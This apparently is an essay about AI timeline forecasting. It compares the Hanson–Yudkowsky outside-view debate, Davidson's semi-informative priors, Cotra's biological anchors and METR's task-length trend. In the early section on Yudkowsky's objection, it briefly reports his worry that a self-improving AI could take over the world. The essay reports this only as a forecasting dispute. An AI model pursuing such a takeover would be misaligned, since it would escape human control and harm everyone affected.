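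A commenter on the 2008 debate compared Hanson's argument to noticing that the last four Miss World winners had successively smaller feet and predicting the next winner's shoe size. The comparison is a little unfair, because Hanson had some explanation for why growth modes might succeed one another. He suggested, for instance, that a new mode may be impossible until the economy reaches a certain size. But a minimum size would explain the delay before each new mode, not why each should be a couple of hundred times faster than the last.

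### Yudkowsky's objection

Yudkowsky cared most about a different conclusion in Hanson's post, that the next transition would bring only moderate inequality. He feared that a single AI might improve itself so fast that it could take over the world, which would make it vital that the first such AI be friendly. Hanson replied that early adopters of new growth modes do gain, but that they seem to have gained less each time. Britain, for example, started the industrial revolution without gaining much over the rest of Western Europe. He thought the gains had shrunk because fewer generations now pass during each doubling, regions depend on each other more, and people share information better, so others can copy an innovation before its inventors displace them.

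This claim has even less evidence behind it than the doubling times, because Hanson gave no measure of inequality for each transition. One reader pointed out that farming and industrial techniques are hard to keep secret, whereas a company can keep an AI's code on its own server. If so, the trend toward sharing information, which Hanson considered robust, may not continue.

Hanson ended the post by warning that people rely too much on inside views, even after hearing that outside views work better, because inside views let them display their knowledge. He told readers to expect "excuses" for treating the next singularity as an exception.

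Yudkowsky answered with the dialogue *The Outside View's Domain* (2008), in which Plato argues that waking comes from sleep and sleep from waking, so life must come from death, and our souls must exist in Hades. His companion Phaecrinon objects that life and death are different from sleep and waking. Plato replies that research has shown the outside view to be superior, and that managers of late projects always claim to be different too. When Phaecrinon says that this argument is unlike Kahneman's, Plato treats that as another excuse, so on his terms no objection could ever count.

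Phaecrinon argues that Kahneman's cases were almost as alike as flips of one coin. Engineers who build something new succeed by calculating from parts they understand. When nobody understands the parts, and people can't even agree which resemblances matter, both methods may fail. He asks why life should resemble the cycle of sleep rather than a candle, which burns out and doesn't relight. He says that two people who argue about causes at least disagree about something they could test, while two people with different "self-evident" reference classes have no way to settle their disagreement.

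Yudkowsky also gives Plato some good arguments. One is that a poor estimate may still be the best one available, so a person who has only watched humans sleep should use them to guess about a cat's sleep. Plato has the last word, suggesting that two people who reason about causes may only be "coming to agreement on folly".

Hanson's reply, *Parsing The Parable* (2008), denied that he had made Plato's claim. He had never said that his outside view was the best one or that it trumped inside views, and he thought the two usually had roughly comparable value. He granted that outside views become less useful when it is unclear which cases to include. But inside views have problems too, because whoever builds one has to choose a few factors to model and guess at the rest. In the comments, Yudkowsky said he had written the parable because the line about excuses annoyed him. He ranked precise inside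 views, such as an aerospace engineer's, above statistical outside views, and ranked imprecise inside views last, including his own reasoning about AI. He therefore didn't claim that his reasoning would beat a good reference class, but he thought Hanson didn't have one.

The following day Yudkowsky published *Surface Analogies and Deep Causes*. According to a summary reproduced by MinibearRex (2012), in *[SEQ RERUN] Surface Analogies and Deep Causes*, he argued that knowing how one thing behaves helps little with another unless the two are especially similar at a deep level. Hanson objected to this division between surface and deep similarity in *Abstraction, Not Analogy*. He wrote that a hammer's texture and colour are superficial if you want to know what it costs to carry, but matter if you want to hang it on a wall. He was right that the relevant features depend on the question, so the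 dispute becomes whether growth rates and the sharing of information are the features that determine what self-improving machines would do. Hanson thought Yudkowsky underrated the abstractions of social science. Yudkowsky accepted them for human economies but doubted that they applied to self-improving machines.

### Reference class tennis

In early 2010 a LessWrong user called taw applied the outside view to AI and got a very different answer. He classed belief in a coming singularity with other beliefs in the coming of a new world, good or bad. By his count none of these had ever come true, so he thought people should dismiss this one too. Yudkowsky replied in *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter* (2010), where he called trading rival reference classes "reference class tennis" and added a class of his own.

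| Who proposed it | Reference class | What it implies about AI |
|---|---|---|
| taw | Beliefs in the coming of a new world | Nothing much will happen |
| Hanson | Jumps to a faster growth mode | The whole economy speeds up, with moderate inequality |
| Yudkowsky | The origin of life, and the change from evolution to human design | A break with the past so large that ordinary forecasts look timid |

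Yudkowsky didn't want anyone to rely on his reference class. He wrote that whatever happens, people will be able to say afterwards that it resembled whichever class fits. He preferred to reason about causes and make weak, vague predictions.

Yudkowsky then set out the evidence without either label. In the homework case, a student planned to finish ten days early and finished one day early, then planned nine and finished two, and so on through many similar cases. This is a good reason to predict one day early for the next assignment and to ignore the student's explanation of why this time is different. For growth modes, the evidence is the four doubling times. Yudkowsky found the inference from these to a doubling time of one or two weeks interesting but unconvincing. He objected more strongly to the further claim that considering other arguments would probably make the estimate worse, since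 the only evidence for that was the homework case.

Hanson thought this unfair. He had engaged with Yudkowsky's arguments at length, well after that June post, and couldn't see how he had tried to stop the conversation. Yudkowsky conceded that Hanson usually didn't try to stop conversations, but maintained that he had done so in the post. Hanson proposed that they openly discuss which abstractions each of them used and how well those had worked in the past. Yudkowsky replied that he had no problem with the proposal phrased that way.

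Hanson and Yudkowsky themselves disagreed about which reference class to use. When Hanson said that the obvious outside view of meeting aliens was the record of past contacts between peoples, Yudkowsky asked why it wasn't the trend toward more peaceful contact as technology improves. As Yudkowsky understood it, Hanson's expectation that AIs would trade with us rested on roughly the same reasoning.

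Several readers defended the outside view. One estimated that even a fairly bad reference class is far more reliable than the best inside view we can realistically expect, and another asked for evidence that Yudkowsky's weak causal predictions do better than chance. Neither side had such evidence. A third wanted a list of topics and dates showing what each style of reasoning had implied and who turned out to be right, which would have been the way to settle the dispute. Another reader mentioned Tetlock's finding that simple rules generally beat experts on politics, and thought that dwelling on homework was something of a caricature. Yudkowsky had not yet read Tetlock's book and suspected that somebody might have devised the rules after the fact.

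In 2021 Garfinkel made a better-informed version of this defence, noting that tournament forecasters coped with the same freedom to choose a reference class. He called this at least a little positive evidence, but acknowledged that the freedom might be far greater elsewhere.

The risk of picking reference classes that favor one's own view is probably greater with AI. Tournament forecasters had their answers scored within months, so a forecaster who kept doing this would lose. Nobody has scored taw, Hanson or Yudkowsky in that way. Garfinkel's evidence does show that rival classes are no reason to give up on the method, as long as people get feedback on their choices.

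### How alike the cases must be

Yudkowsky had held much the same view of what counts as an outside view since at least 2005, when he wrote in a mailing-list message, *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, that you have one when you can find out what happened "the last dozen times someone tried pretty much the same thing". In his 2021 comment on Kokotajlo's post, he turned this into a rule: if the new case differs from the members of the class more than they differ from one another, the argument is an analogy rather than an outside view.

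The curriculum project passes because Kahneman's team differed from the other teams Fox remembered about as much as those teams differed from each other.

It is harder to judge whether machine intelligence belongs in the same class as Hanson's growth modes. Human brains did the thinking in hunting, farming and industry. Machines that think at the speed of transistors and redesign themselves would be a bigger change than any between those modes, and on that reading Hanson has an analogy rather than a reference class. But he also counted the evolution of animal brains over half a billion years, and a machine economy may differ from an industrial one no more than an industrial economy differs from animal evolution. Machine intelligence then fits the class, because the class is so mixed that almost anything would.

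So the rule favours whoever assembles the most mixed class. It would be more sensible to expect a wide range of outcomes from a mixed class, which should have made Hanson wary of a range as narrow as 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. The rule also doesn't account for the number of cases, and three jumps would be a small sample even if they were all alike.

A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum raised a more general objection. Yudkowsky's example was predicting how late you will be with this year's Christmas presents from how late you were in previous years. The commenter replied that treating those years as alike is also a judgement, because the year you are predicting isn't a random past year and you still have to decide whether to use the last ten years, your adult life or your whole life. Hanson had made a similar argument in 2008, when he agreed that comparisons get harder as things differ more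 but saw no sharp point at which they become useless.

I think the objection succeeds against any fixed boundary between reference classes and analogies. But the commenter granted that the judgement about Christmas is much easier than the one about AI, so most of Yudkowsky's case stands. Using ten years of Christmases instead of twenty gives nearly the same answer, whereas switching from Hanson's class to taw's changes the forecast from an economy that doubles every few weeks to no change.

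### What the name added

Hanson also made the growth-mode argument without mentioning the outside view, which helps show what the phrase contributed. In the abstract of the December 2000 version of the paper, he wrote that the record "weakly suggests" a faster mode within a century. In IEEE Spectrum, he said we would be fools to expect every pattern to continue, but also pretty foolish to ignore the ones we see. The article's confident opening was partly the magazine's doing. Hanson noted on his blog that his last draft had said the future "may" bring such a change. In these versions, Hanson uses a few past jumps as a rough guide, which is about what the evidence supports.

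The blog post uses the same jumps but opens with Kahneman and Lovallo and closes by warning readers against excuses. That warning draws its authority from research on planning, none of which tested forecasts from a handful of economic revolutions. It is reasonable as a general caution, because people too often claim that their own case is special, but it doesn't help readers judge whether a particular objection, such as the one about secret code, is sound.

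The meaning of "the outside view" was clear in this debate. Hanson had published his doubling times and the steps from them to the forecast, and Yudkowsky knew exactly what he was rejecting. Kokotajlo's complaint about borrowed credibility applies here, but not his complaint that he can't tell what people mean by the phrase.

The phrase also drew attention away from the question that divided Hanson and Yudkowsky, which was whether one AI project could leave the rest of the world behind. Much of their first exchange was about which method deserved more trust. They argued about the question at length only later, in a long series of posts that began in November 2008 and that they collected in a 2013 book. In June, Hanson had said that he looked forward to a clear inside analysis of the question, and that so far he had only seen people say that nobody knew enough to rule out the possibility.

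## Generic priors: Davidson's and Cotra's estimates of when AGI arrives

Tom Davidson, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, tried to estimate the probability of AGI from even less evidence than Hanson's few jumps in growth. In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021), he asks readers to imagine someone who went into isolation in 1956, when a conference at Dartmouth founded the field of AI. Once a year this person learns how many people work on AI, how much computing power they use, and whether they have built AGI yet. Davidson wanted to know what probability this person should give to AGI by the end of 2036. By AGI he meant programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost.

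Davidson described this as an "outside view" approach and cited Kahneman. It yields a generic prior.

### The formula

Davidson started from a rule that the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace used to estimate the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow, given only that it has risen on each of the past *k* days. Laplace treated each day as a trial with the same unknown chance of success, and assumed at the outset that every value of that chance was equally likely. He concluded that the sun will rise tomorrow with probability (*k* + 1)/(*k* + 2). If you treat each year of AI research as a trial, and count 64 failures between 1956 and 2020, the rule gives a 20 percent chance of AGI by 2036.

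Davidson rejected that answer because the rule makes early success too likely. In 1956, it would have given a 50 percent probability of AGI within one year and 91 percent within ten. Ambitious research projects almost never succeed that fast, and anyone in 1956 could have known that.

So he replaced the 50 percent with a first-trial probability of 1/*N*, where *N* can be as large as seems reasonable. After *n* failures the chance that the next trial succeeds is 1/(*N* + *n*). The chance of failing *m* more times in a row is then

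(*N* + *n* − 1)/(*N* + *n*) × (*N* + *n*)/(*N* + *n* + 1) × … × (*N* + *n* + *m* − 2)/(*N* + *n* + *m* − 1).

Each numerator after the first cancels the denominator before it, which leaves (*N* + *n* − 1)/(*N* + *n* + *m* − 1). The chance of at least one success is 1 minus that fraction, or *m*/(*N* + *n* + *m* − 1). With *n* = 64 and *m* = 16, for the years to 2036, the results are:

| *N* | Calculation | Chance of AGI by 2036 |
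|---|---|---|
| 2 (Laplace's rule) | 16/81 | 20% |
| 100 | 16/179 | 8.9% |
| 300 | 16/379 | 4.2% |
| 1,000 | 16/1,079 | 1.5% |

The formula gives even odds of success within the first *N* − 1 years. Another setting controls how fast failures lower the estimate. Davidson thought they could reasonably lower it twice as fast as they do here, which would cut the 8.9 percent to 6.4 percent but barely change the lower figures.

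The formula can also be used to test the common sceptical argument that AGI must be far off because people have tried and failed to build it for decades. If *N* is 300, sixty-four failures only reduce the yearly chance from 1 in 300 to 1 in 364. Somebody who puts the chance of AGI by 2036 far below 5 percent can't justify that from the failures alone. They must also have thought, before the research began, that it would probably take hundreds or thousands of years. Davidson made an exception for people who rely on evidence he had left out, such as a measure of how far there is still to go.

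### Choosing N

Almost everything depends on *N*, and this is where the reference classes come in. To get from a class to a number, Davidson asked how often things of that kind succeed within some period, then solved for the *N* that gives the same frequency. A 25 percent chance of success within 100 years, for example, means an *N* of about 300. He used four classes:

| Reference class | First-trial probability it suggests | How informative Davidson found it |
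|---|---|---|
| Ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build | Above 1/3,000; about 1/300 on a conservative estimate, 1/50 on an optimistic one | Most |
| High-impact technologies that scientific fields were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1/100, or more aggressively below 1/300 | Weakly |
| Technologies that transformed work and society | Below 1/130 | Somewhat |
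| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | Least |

Davidson had the best data for the conjectures, the class he thought least like AGI. For the first class, he listed 11 scientific and technological successes, with a median completion time of 75 years. Using that median directly would make *N* 76 and the chance of AGI by 2036 about 10 percent. His conservative estimate was lower, at 1/300, partly because a list of successes leaves out failed fields, which nobody had counted. For the third class, he assumed two past transformations, the same number as Hanson's jumps in human history, but allowed that neither might be comparable to AGI.

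Davidson called all four arguments "fairly weak" and thought that a reasonable person could differ from his figures by a factor of three or more. He favoured a range from 1/1,000 to 1/100, and 1/300 if he had to pick. Kokotajlo used these four classes as his example of an outside view "complete with a dataset", which overstates the data behind them.

Reviewers proposed other reference classes, including ancient ambitions (such as immortality, teleportation, flying to the moon and turning lead into gold) and the time from an idea to its realisation, as with flight from the ancient Greeks to the Wright brothers. Davidson wasn't sure what values these would give if someone worked them through. The values could vary widely, since people have flown to the moon but nobody has become immortal.

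### Researchers and computing power as trials

A calendar year is an odd unit of effort, since far more people work on AI now than in 1960. Davidson therefore repeated the calculation with two other definitions of a trial. In the first, a trial is a 1 percent increase in the total number of years researchers have ever spent on AI. He set the first-trial probability so that a field growing at 4.3 percent a year, the average for American research, would get the same forecast as before. He estimated that AI was growing at about 11 percent a year, which means more trials each year and a higher probability of AGI. In the second, a trial is a 1 percent increase in the largest amount of computation used to develop a single AI system, which he expected to keep rising quickly.

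| What counts as a trial | Low | Central | High | High, counting failures only from 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| 1% more researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| 1% more computation | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

For his final estimate, Davidson gave each version an initial weight of 30 percent and kept 10 percent for the possibility that AGI is impossible. He then reduced the weight of any version that would have led people to expect AGI before 2020. This gave an 8 percent chance of AGI by 2036, with a range of 1 to 18 percent across plausible inputs, and a 20 percent chance by 2100. He set the weights by intuition.

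The computation version also uses some evidence that Davidson had meant to exclude. Five sixths of its weight goes to estimates of the computation involved in a human childhood or in all of evolution. He acknowledged that this departed somewhat from the spirit of the exercise, but included the estimates because other methods had given broadly similar results.

### What the reviewers objected to

Three academic reviews accompany the report. Joe Halpern, a computer scientist, called the report the most serious attempt he had seen to estimate when AGI will arrive, but added that he "wouldn't bet money on the conclusions". He objected to summing up so much ignorance in one probability. You would give heads a 50 percent chance both for a coin you know is fair and for a coin you know nothing about, but you should be much surer of the first figure. He also suspected that ten clever people would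 think of relevant factors Davidson had missed, such as a government hostile to AI research.

Halpern wanted to keep a set of probabilities, each with its own weight, and choose actions that limit later regret. Davidson replied with an example in which investing in AI safety is worth 3 if AGI is near and nothing if it is far, while not investing is worth 1 either way. AGI is far according to four out of five equally credible estimates. Investing is therefore worth three fifths on average, less than the 1 from not investing, so someone who maximises the expected payoff doesn't invest. But the most they can regret is 1 if they invest and 2 if they don't, so someone who wants to limit regret does invest. Davidson accepted that his single figure suits only decisions that maximise the expected payoff, and that readers should treat it as one perspective among several.

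The philosophers Alan Hájek and Jeremy Strasser thought the reported numbers were too precise. The third reviewer, Robin Hanson, opened his *Review of “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2020) by contrasting mathematical papers that state their assumptions at the start with papers that make readers search for them. The published report does list its inputs at the start, but much of the reasoning behind *N* is in separate documents.

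A critic of Open Philanthropy later described the academic reviews as strongly negative, meaning that anyone who agreed with them wouldn't base decisions on the report. Davidson disputed this for Halpern's review and for Hájek and Strasser's. He said they had objected to the precision of his figures and to his use of a single probability, but hadn't argued that the estimate was too high or too low.

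A reader of an explanatory post, *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, went further and called the approach "useless", because it makes no sense to speak of a first trial at building AGI, let alone to give it a probability. Davidson agreed that the literal picture is wrong, since it makes 1956 the most likely year. He tested versions in which researchers must solve several independent problems. With *N* at 300 and the chance of success over the first century held fixed, the probability of AGI by 2036 rose from 4.2 percent to 5.4 percent with two problems and 6.9 percent with a hundred. These tests answer the complaint about the shape of the model, but they don't justify the choice of *N*, which the reader also criticized and which is the weakest part of the report.

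### Using the model in 2026

Davidson deliberately excluded evidence about what AI systems can do, how fast they are improving, what fraction of the way to AGI they have come, and when AI researchers expect it to arrive. He wanted a starting point that people who disagree about this evidence could share. Someone who starts at 5 percent can then ask whether the excluded evidence should raise or lower that figure.

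Davidson called the evidence he used "outside view considerations" and the evidence he excluded "inside-view" considerations. He therefore classed the extrapolation of AI progress and the forecasts of AI researchers as inside-view, although Kokotajlo's list of things people call the outside view included both trends and expert surveys. Readers of Davidson's report can see what he meant because he lists what he counted, but someone who hears only that "the outside view says 8 percent" can't tell that the estimate omits the experts' opinions.

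The figure is also out of date. For forecasts about 2036, *n* + *m* is always 80, so the calendar-year formula reduces to the number of years left divided by *N* + 79. With *N* at 300, the chance falls by about a quarter of a percentage point every year that passes without AGI, and it was 2.9 percent at the end of 2025. The formula would give the same result if AI had made no progress since 2020.

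Davidson had anticipated part of this. In 2021 he thought his near-term probabilities were too high because AI systems were nowhere near AGI, so he offered a version for readers who felt able to rule out AGI before 2025. That version lowers his overall estimate for 2036 from 8 to 4.6 percent. Nobody built AGI in his sense before 2025, so 4.6 percent is now the better reading of his model, if one keeps his 2021 forecasts for researchers and computation. But the estimate still ignores what AI systems have been able to do since 1956, so a reader in 2026 who relies on it alone leaves out most of what is known about the question.

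Davidson's report also suggests, as future work, testing the method on technologies that people in 1920 expected to be important. That test would give the most direct evidence of whether this kind of prior deserves any trust.

### Cotra's biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra, Davidson's colleague, had taken nearly the opposite approach a year earlier, in a report on when "transformative AI" would arrive. She gave a 10 percent chance by 2031, 50 percent by 2052 and almost 80 percent by 2100, according to *Biological Anchors*, a 2022 summary by the blogger Scott Alexander on Astral Codex Ten. The two reports forecast slightly different things, but Davidson's 20 percent by 2100 is still far from Cotra's almost 80 percent, even though both estimates came from one organisation and people have called both the outside view.

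Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander's 2026 look back, describes the inputs to her calculation of when the necessary computation would become affordable. They rest on different kinds of inference:

| Input | Source | Kind of inference |
|---|---|---|
| Computation needed with the methods of 2020 | The human brain, and evolution | Analogy |
| Weight given to each of these guesses | How plausible Cotra found it | Judgement |
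| Price of computation | Past prices | Trend |
| Spending on computation | Past growth and likely investment | Trend and judgement |
| Progress in algorithms, which lets the same computation do more | Mainly one study of image-recognition programs | Trend, which Cotra then slowed down by judgement |

The analogies cover a wide range. By the figures in Davidson's report, a human brain performs about 10²⁴ operations in its first thirty years, roughly three times what OpenAI used to train its language model GPT-3 in 2020. Cotra estimated that the nervous systems of all animals throughout evolution performed 10⁴¹. Between these she considered systems with the computing power of a brain, trained on tasks that take seconds, weeks or years. *Roodman's thoughts on biological anchors* quotes David Roodman, an economist who reviewed a draft and whose main objection was to this "ecumenical" approach.

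Kokotajlo had good reason to put the model on both of his lists. Most of its inputs are trends and comparisons that don't describe how anyone would design an AGI. But the model connects them with a causal claim, that computation is what limits AI and that enough of it would produce AGI, so someone who rejects this claim has no reason to use the trends to forecast AGI.

### Yudkowsky's critique and Karnofsky's reply

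Yudkowsky's *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (December 2021) attacks the method in another dialogue. It begins in 1988, when Moravec projects human-level AI for about 2010 in *Mind Children*. An imaginary Yudkowsky replies that the future is hard to predict. Moravec complains that one could say this against any forecast, and Yudkowsky agrees.

His main argument was that brains and computers use computation so differently that you can infer very little about one from a figure for the other. He also expected researchers to find new methods that would make the calculation irrelevant. He thought people could predict that AGI would come eventually, since the brain shows that the problem has a solution, but he believed that they almost never get the dates of such things right until about two years beforehand, if then. Separately, his own understanding of AI made him think that Cotra's dates were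 too late.

The essay's subtitle is "The Trick That Never Works", and one reader who defended it thought its whole point was that such forecasts had repeatedly failed, and counted three examples. On that reading, Yudkowsky was dismissing Cotra's estimate because earlier estimates of the same type had failed. This is an argument from a small reference class, the kind he had rejected when Hanson made it. But Yudkowsky also gave a causal explanation for the failures, and his case rests more on that explanation than on the number of failures.

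Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, answered the same month. He thought the essay gave the false impression that Cotra assumed transformative AI would come from modern machine learning. He found the report more useful for bounding the date than for pinpointing it. It estimates when a crude, expensive route would become affordable, and if somebody finds a better route, transformative AI will arrive sooner. On this reading, a late median doesn't count against the report, because the median is a rough upper limit on the date.

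Yudkowsky had already had his imaginary Open Philanthropy make a version of this defence. He replied that if new methods will predictably produce AGI first, then 2050 is an overestimate and the forecasters should name an earlier date. And if people waste a great deal of computation because they don't know how to build AI, 2050 isn't a good upper limit either. The second point is stronger, because such a limit holds only if the crude route works.

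### How the estimates have fared

In 2022, Cotra moved her median to about 2040. The following year, Davidson, whose earlier prior had excluded how AI works, published a forecast based on it. His model built on Cotra's and added the possibility that AI would speed up AI research, and its median moved from 2053 to 2043.

In 2025 John Crox checked the inputs to Davidson's newer model against figures from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. According to Alexander's account on Astral Codex Ten, Davidson and Cotra had come close on spending and the price of computation but had badly underestimated progress in algorithms. They assumed it would make training about 30 percent more efficient each year, but the figure was nearer 200 percent. Overall, they expected the effective computation behind the largest systems to grow 3.6 times a year, and it grew 10.7 times. Alexander puts the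 gap to be crossed at about twelve orders of magnitude, which takes 22 years at the expected rate and 12 at the actual rate. With Epoch's numbers, Davidson's model gives a date of 2030.

Cotra had warned that she spent the least time on her estimate of algorithmic progress. Her main source found that the computation needed to match a 2012 image-recognition program halved every 16 months, an improvement of about 68 percent a year. She assumed an even slower rate for transformative AI, reasoning that researchers improve faster on a narrow benchmark than on something so broad. Later research found that progress is faster on hard tasks, where there is more left to improve, so her adjustment made the error larger.

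The analogies drew much of the criticism but had little effect on the forecast. The highest and lowest guesses roughly cancel out, so a forecaster who keeps only the guess based on a brain-sized system working on tasks of hours or days gets nearly the same date. Marius Hobbhahn, an AI safety researcher, noticed in 2022 that Cotra had used single values for algorithmic progress and prices where she should have used ranges, which made the forecast look more certain than it was.

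Nobody has built AGI yet, so none of these dates has been fully tested. Astral Codex Ten says Yudkowsky was right that 2050 was too late, though no new method of the kind he expected has replaced the current one. Cotra's assumption that progress would be smooth and measurable has held up better than her date.

One critic of Open Philanthropy suspected that its funders used these reports to discount people with shorter timelines. In what the critic called a very crude account, funders blamed the difference on "inside-view bias" because they thought safety researchers were people already optimistic about scaling. The critic also suspected them of giving far too much weight to Davidson's priors and treating Cotra's weights on her anchors as a justified default. If any funder did reason this way, the label misled them, because Cotra's weights were as much one person's judgement as the forecasts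 they were discounting.

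## Extending a trend: task length, revenue and the choice of line

Since Cotra's report, forecasters have been able to extend a more direct trend, the length of the tasks that AI models can complete. METR, a research group that tests what AI models can do, publishes a chart of this trend. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes how researchers and businesspeople repost the chart, often to suggest that AI may soon replace a large share of office workers.

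### How METR measures task length

In its January 2026 release, METR (2026) used 228 tasks, mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with results that a computer can check. METR pays skilled people to do many of the tasks and records how long they take. An AI model then attempts each task several times. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length, measured by how long skilled people take, at which it succeeds on half its attempts. The horizon doesn't measure how long the model works, and AI agents typically finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

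METR gets the horizon by fitting a curve to each model's results. The curve gives the chance of success on a task of length *t* as

1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*).

When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is one half, so *h* is the 50% horizon. The parameter *β* sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. A model with an *h* of 12 hours and a *β* of 0.6 succeeds at least 80 percent of the time only on tasks of up to about 1.2 hours.

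The horizons lie close to a straight line when plotted on a logarithmic scale against release date, so they double at a fairly regular interval. METR calculated this doubling time for three periods, and each gives a different date by which an AI could do a month of work.

| Models included | Doubling time | Horizon reaches a work-month |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196.5 days | July 2028 |
| Since 2023 | 130.8 days | September 2027 |
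| Since 2024 | 88.6 days | February 2027 |

The dates start from Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025 and which had a horizon of 320 minutes. A work-month of 167 hours is 10,020 minutes, about 31 times as long. Five doublings multiply the horizon by 32, so reaching a work-month takes just under five. Five doublings take a little over 14 months at 88.6 days each, and about two years and eight months at 196.5 days each.

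The projected dates span 17 months, although all the projections use the same measure and assume the same shape of curve. The starting point is also uncertain. METR's 95 percent interval for Opus 4.5 ran from 170 to 729 minutes, and that range shifts the projected date for work-month tasks by about six months on the fastest line and more than a year on the slowest.

### The window

Kokotajlo lists a trend as an inside view once it comes with an argument for why it is the right one. A forecaster using METR's chart can do little without such an argument, because she has to choose which series to extend, from what year, and along what kind of curve, and she can't make those choices from the data alone.

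Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, describes a forecast that went wrong because of the choice of window. In January 2026 she forecast the longest horizon that METR would measure by the end of the year. The trend since 2019 implied somewhat less than 20 hours, but she guessed 24 because she thought recent progress might have been faster. The 88.6-day line would have given about 120. Within weeks METR put Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after Opus 4.5, at about 12 hours. The fastest line had implied just under 10 hours for that date and the slowest about 7, both too low. But the estimate's interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so this measurement was consistent with either line.

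Noise like this affects short windows more than long ones. *How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 tasks in METR's original data fell between one and four hours, the range through which the best models advanced in 2025. *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* accepts that the trend is visible over several years, but argues that the measure can't distinguish between models that plainly differ in ability. For example, the intervals for GPT-4 (March 2023) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) overlap substantially.

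A forecaster who prefers the short window anyway needs to say what changed in 2024 and why the change will last. Kokotajlo attributed the change to AI companies beginning to scale up reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and its training rewards success. He thought they couldn't keep this up once it took most of their computing power, so in December 2025 he leaned toward a return to the slower long-run rate. By April 2026 new models had stayed on the fast trend, and he had cut his estimate of the current doubling time from five and a half months to four. His explanation may still turn out to be right, but he had the timing wrong.

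Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, gives a different reason for caution. He recalculated the horizons of 26 models without assuming that difficulty for an AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. He found that between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks are hardly any more difficult for AI. A model can therefore go from 3 minutes to 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. GPT-4o, released in 2024, had a horizon of about five minutes, so a trend measured from that year starts in the range where gains are easier. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of 60 minutes, and Opus 4.5 reached 320 nine months later, a doubling every 113 days. That is slower than 88.6 days but still much faster than the trend since 2019. However, it is based on only two noisy points.

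### The curve

METR fits an exponential, in which each doubling takes the same time. In its 2025 paper, METR also tried a straight line and a hyperbola, which reaches infinity on a definite date. The exponential fitted much better than either. METR rejected a curve that levels off because it saw no sign of levelling and because small changes in the early data would move the plateau almost anywhere.

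The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Kokotajlo, prefers a curve that bends upward, for a theoretical reason. If AI systems will one day outperform people at tasks of any length, their horizon will then be infinite, and an exponential never reaches infinity. On Kokotajlo's December 2025 settings, an AI that can replace an AI company's coding staff arrives in 2029 if the curve bends upward and in 2034 if it doesn't. With an exponential and a recent doubling time of about four months, it arrives in 2030.

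The theoretical argument is sound, but it doesn't establish when the bend begins. It also depends on interpreting the horizon as the task length beyond which hiring a person is the better choice. Someone who interprets the horizon only as a score on METR's tasks can still expect it to grow exponentially.

The group also had to decide how long to trust a trend. It used a generic rule of thumb that a trend will last about as long as it has lasted so far. METR's series began in 2019, so the rule supports extending it to the early 2030s but not to the 2050s.

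### The series

METR's tasks are tidier than most work because they are self-contained, and a person attempting one has about as much background as a new employee. METR has found that models do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result instead of running an automatic check. Epoch AI found that AI progress had accelerated on three measures, but these were mostly in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to verify and companies can most readily use reinforcement learning.

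Companies have begun to publish figures from their own staff's work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October, the share of research tasks that agents completed rose from 23 to 46 percent for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent for tasks of four to eight hours. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam uses such data to argue that extrapolations from METR's chart badly overstate what AI can do in real work, and that the gap is growing. He finds that OpenAI's real-world horizon at 80 percent success grew far more slowly between June and October than those extrapolations predicted.

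The evidence supports him on the level of ability. In February, Opus 4.6 completed 12-hour tasks half the time on METR's suite, while in October OpenAI's agents still succeeded on just under half of two-to-four-hour tasks. The speed of progress is less clear. OpenAI's agents did better on four-to-eight-hour tasks in October than they had on two-to-four-hour tasks in March. Tasks twice as long had become easier for them within seven months, which is at least as fast as METR's slowest trend line. Naam's figures cover a shorter period and use a stricter standard of success, and either could explain the difference.

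*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* makes the more basic objection that AI ability, unlike temperature, has no measure with units of equal size. Whether AI is "improving exponentially" therefore depends partly on the choice of scale. Fithian's result is an example in METR's own data. The objection weakens claims about the shape of progress more than claims that AI will pass a particular test by a particular date.

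### The correction, the ceiling and the November release

METR (2026) explained in March that its fits had mistakenly included a penalty that made every curve too shallow, which raised the horizons of strong models. The correction lowered recent 50% horizons by up to 20 percent. If the doubling times stay the same, a 20 percent cut delays the date when horizons reach a work-month by about one month on the fastest line and two on the slowest. The choice of window changes that date by much more.

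The same post shows that, oddly, passing more easy tasks can lower a model's estimated horizon. Opus 4.6 occasionally failed very easy tasks. When METR changed the model's results to count every task under 15 minutes as passed, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, because the fitted curve no longer had to stay shallow to allow for those failures. When METR left out the publicly available tasks, the horizon was 7 hours 11 minutes. METR thinks the choice of tasks matters more than the choice of formula and often leaves a factor of two of uncertainty in both directions.

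METR's suite also has no task that takes a person more than 30 hours. In January, METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and used estimates for the rest. In May 2026, when it added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. A work-month is ten times as long as 16 hours, so more than three of the five doublings in the worked example are beyond what the suite can reliably measure. In a January note on the limitations of the time horizon, published by METR (2026), one of its main authors argued that many people overstate the precision of the measurements and draw conclusions that the evidence doesn't fully support.

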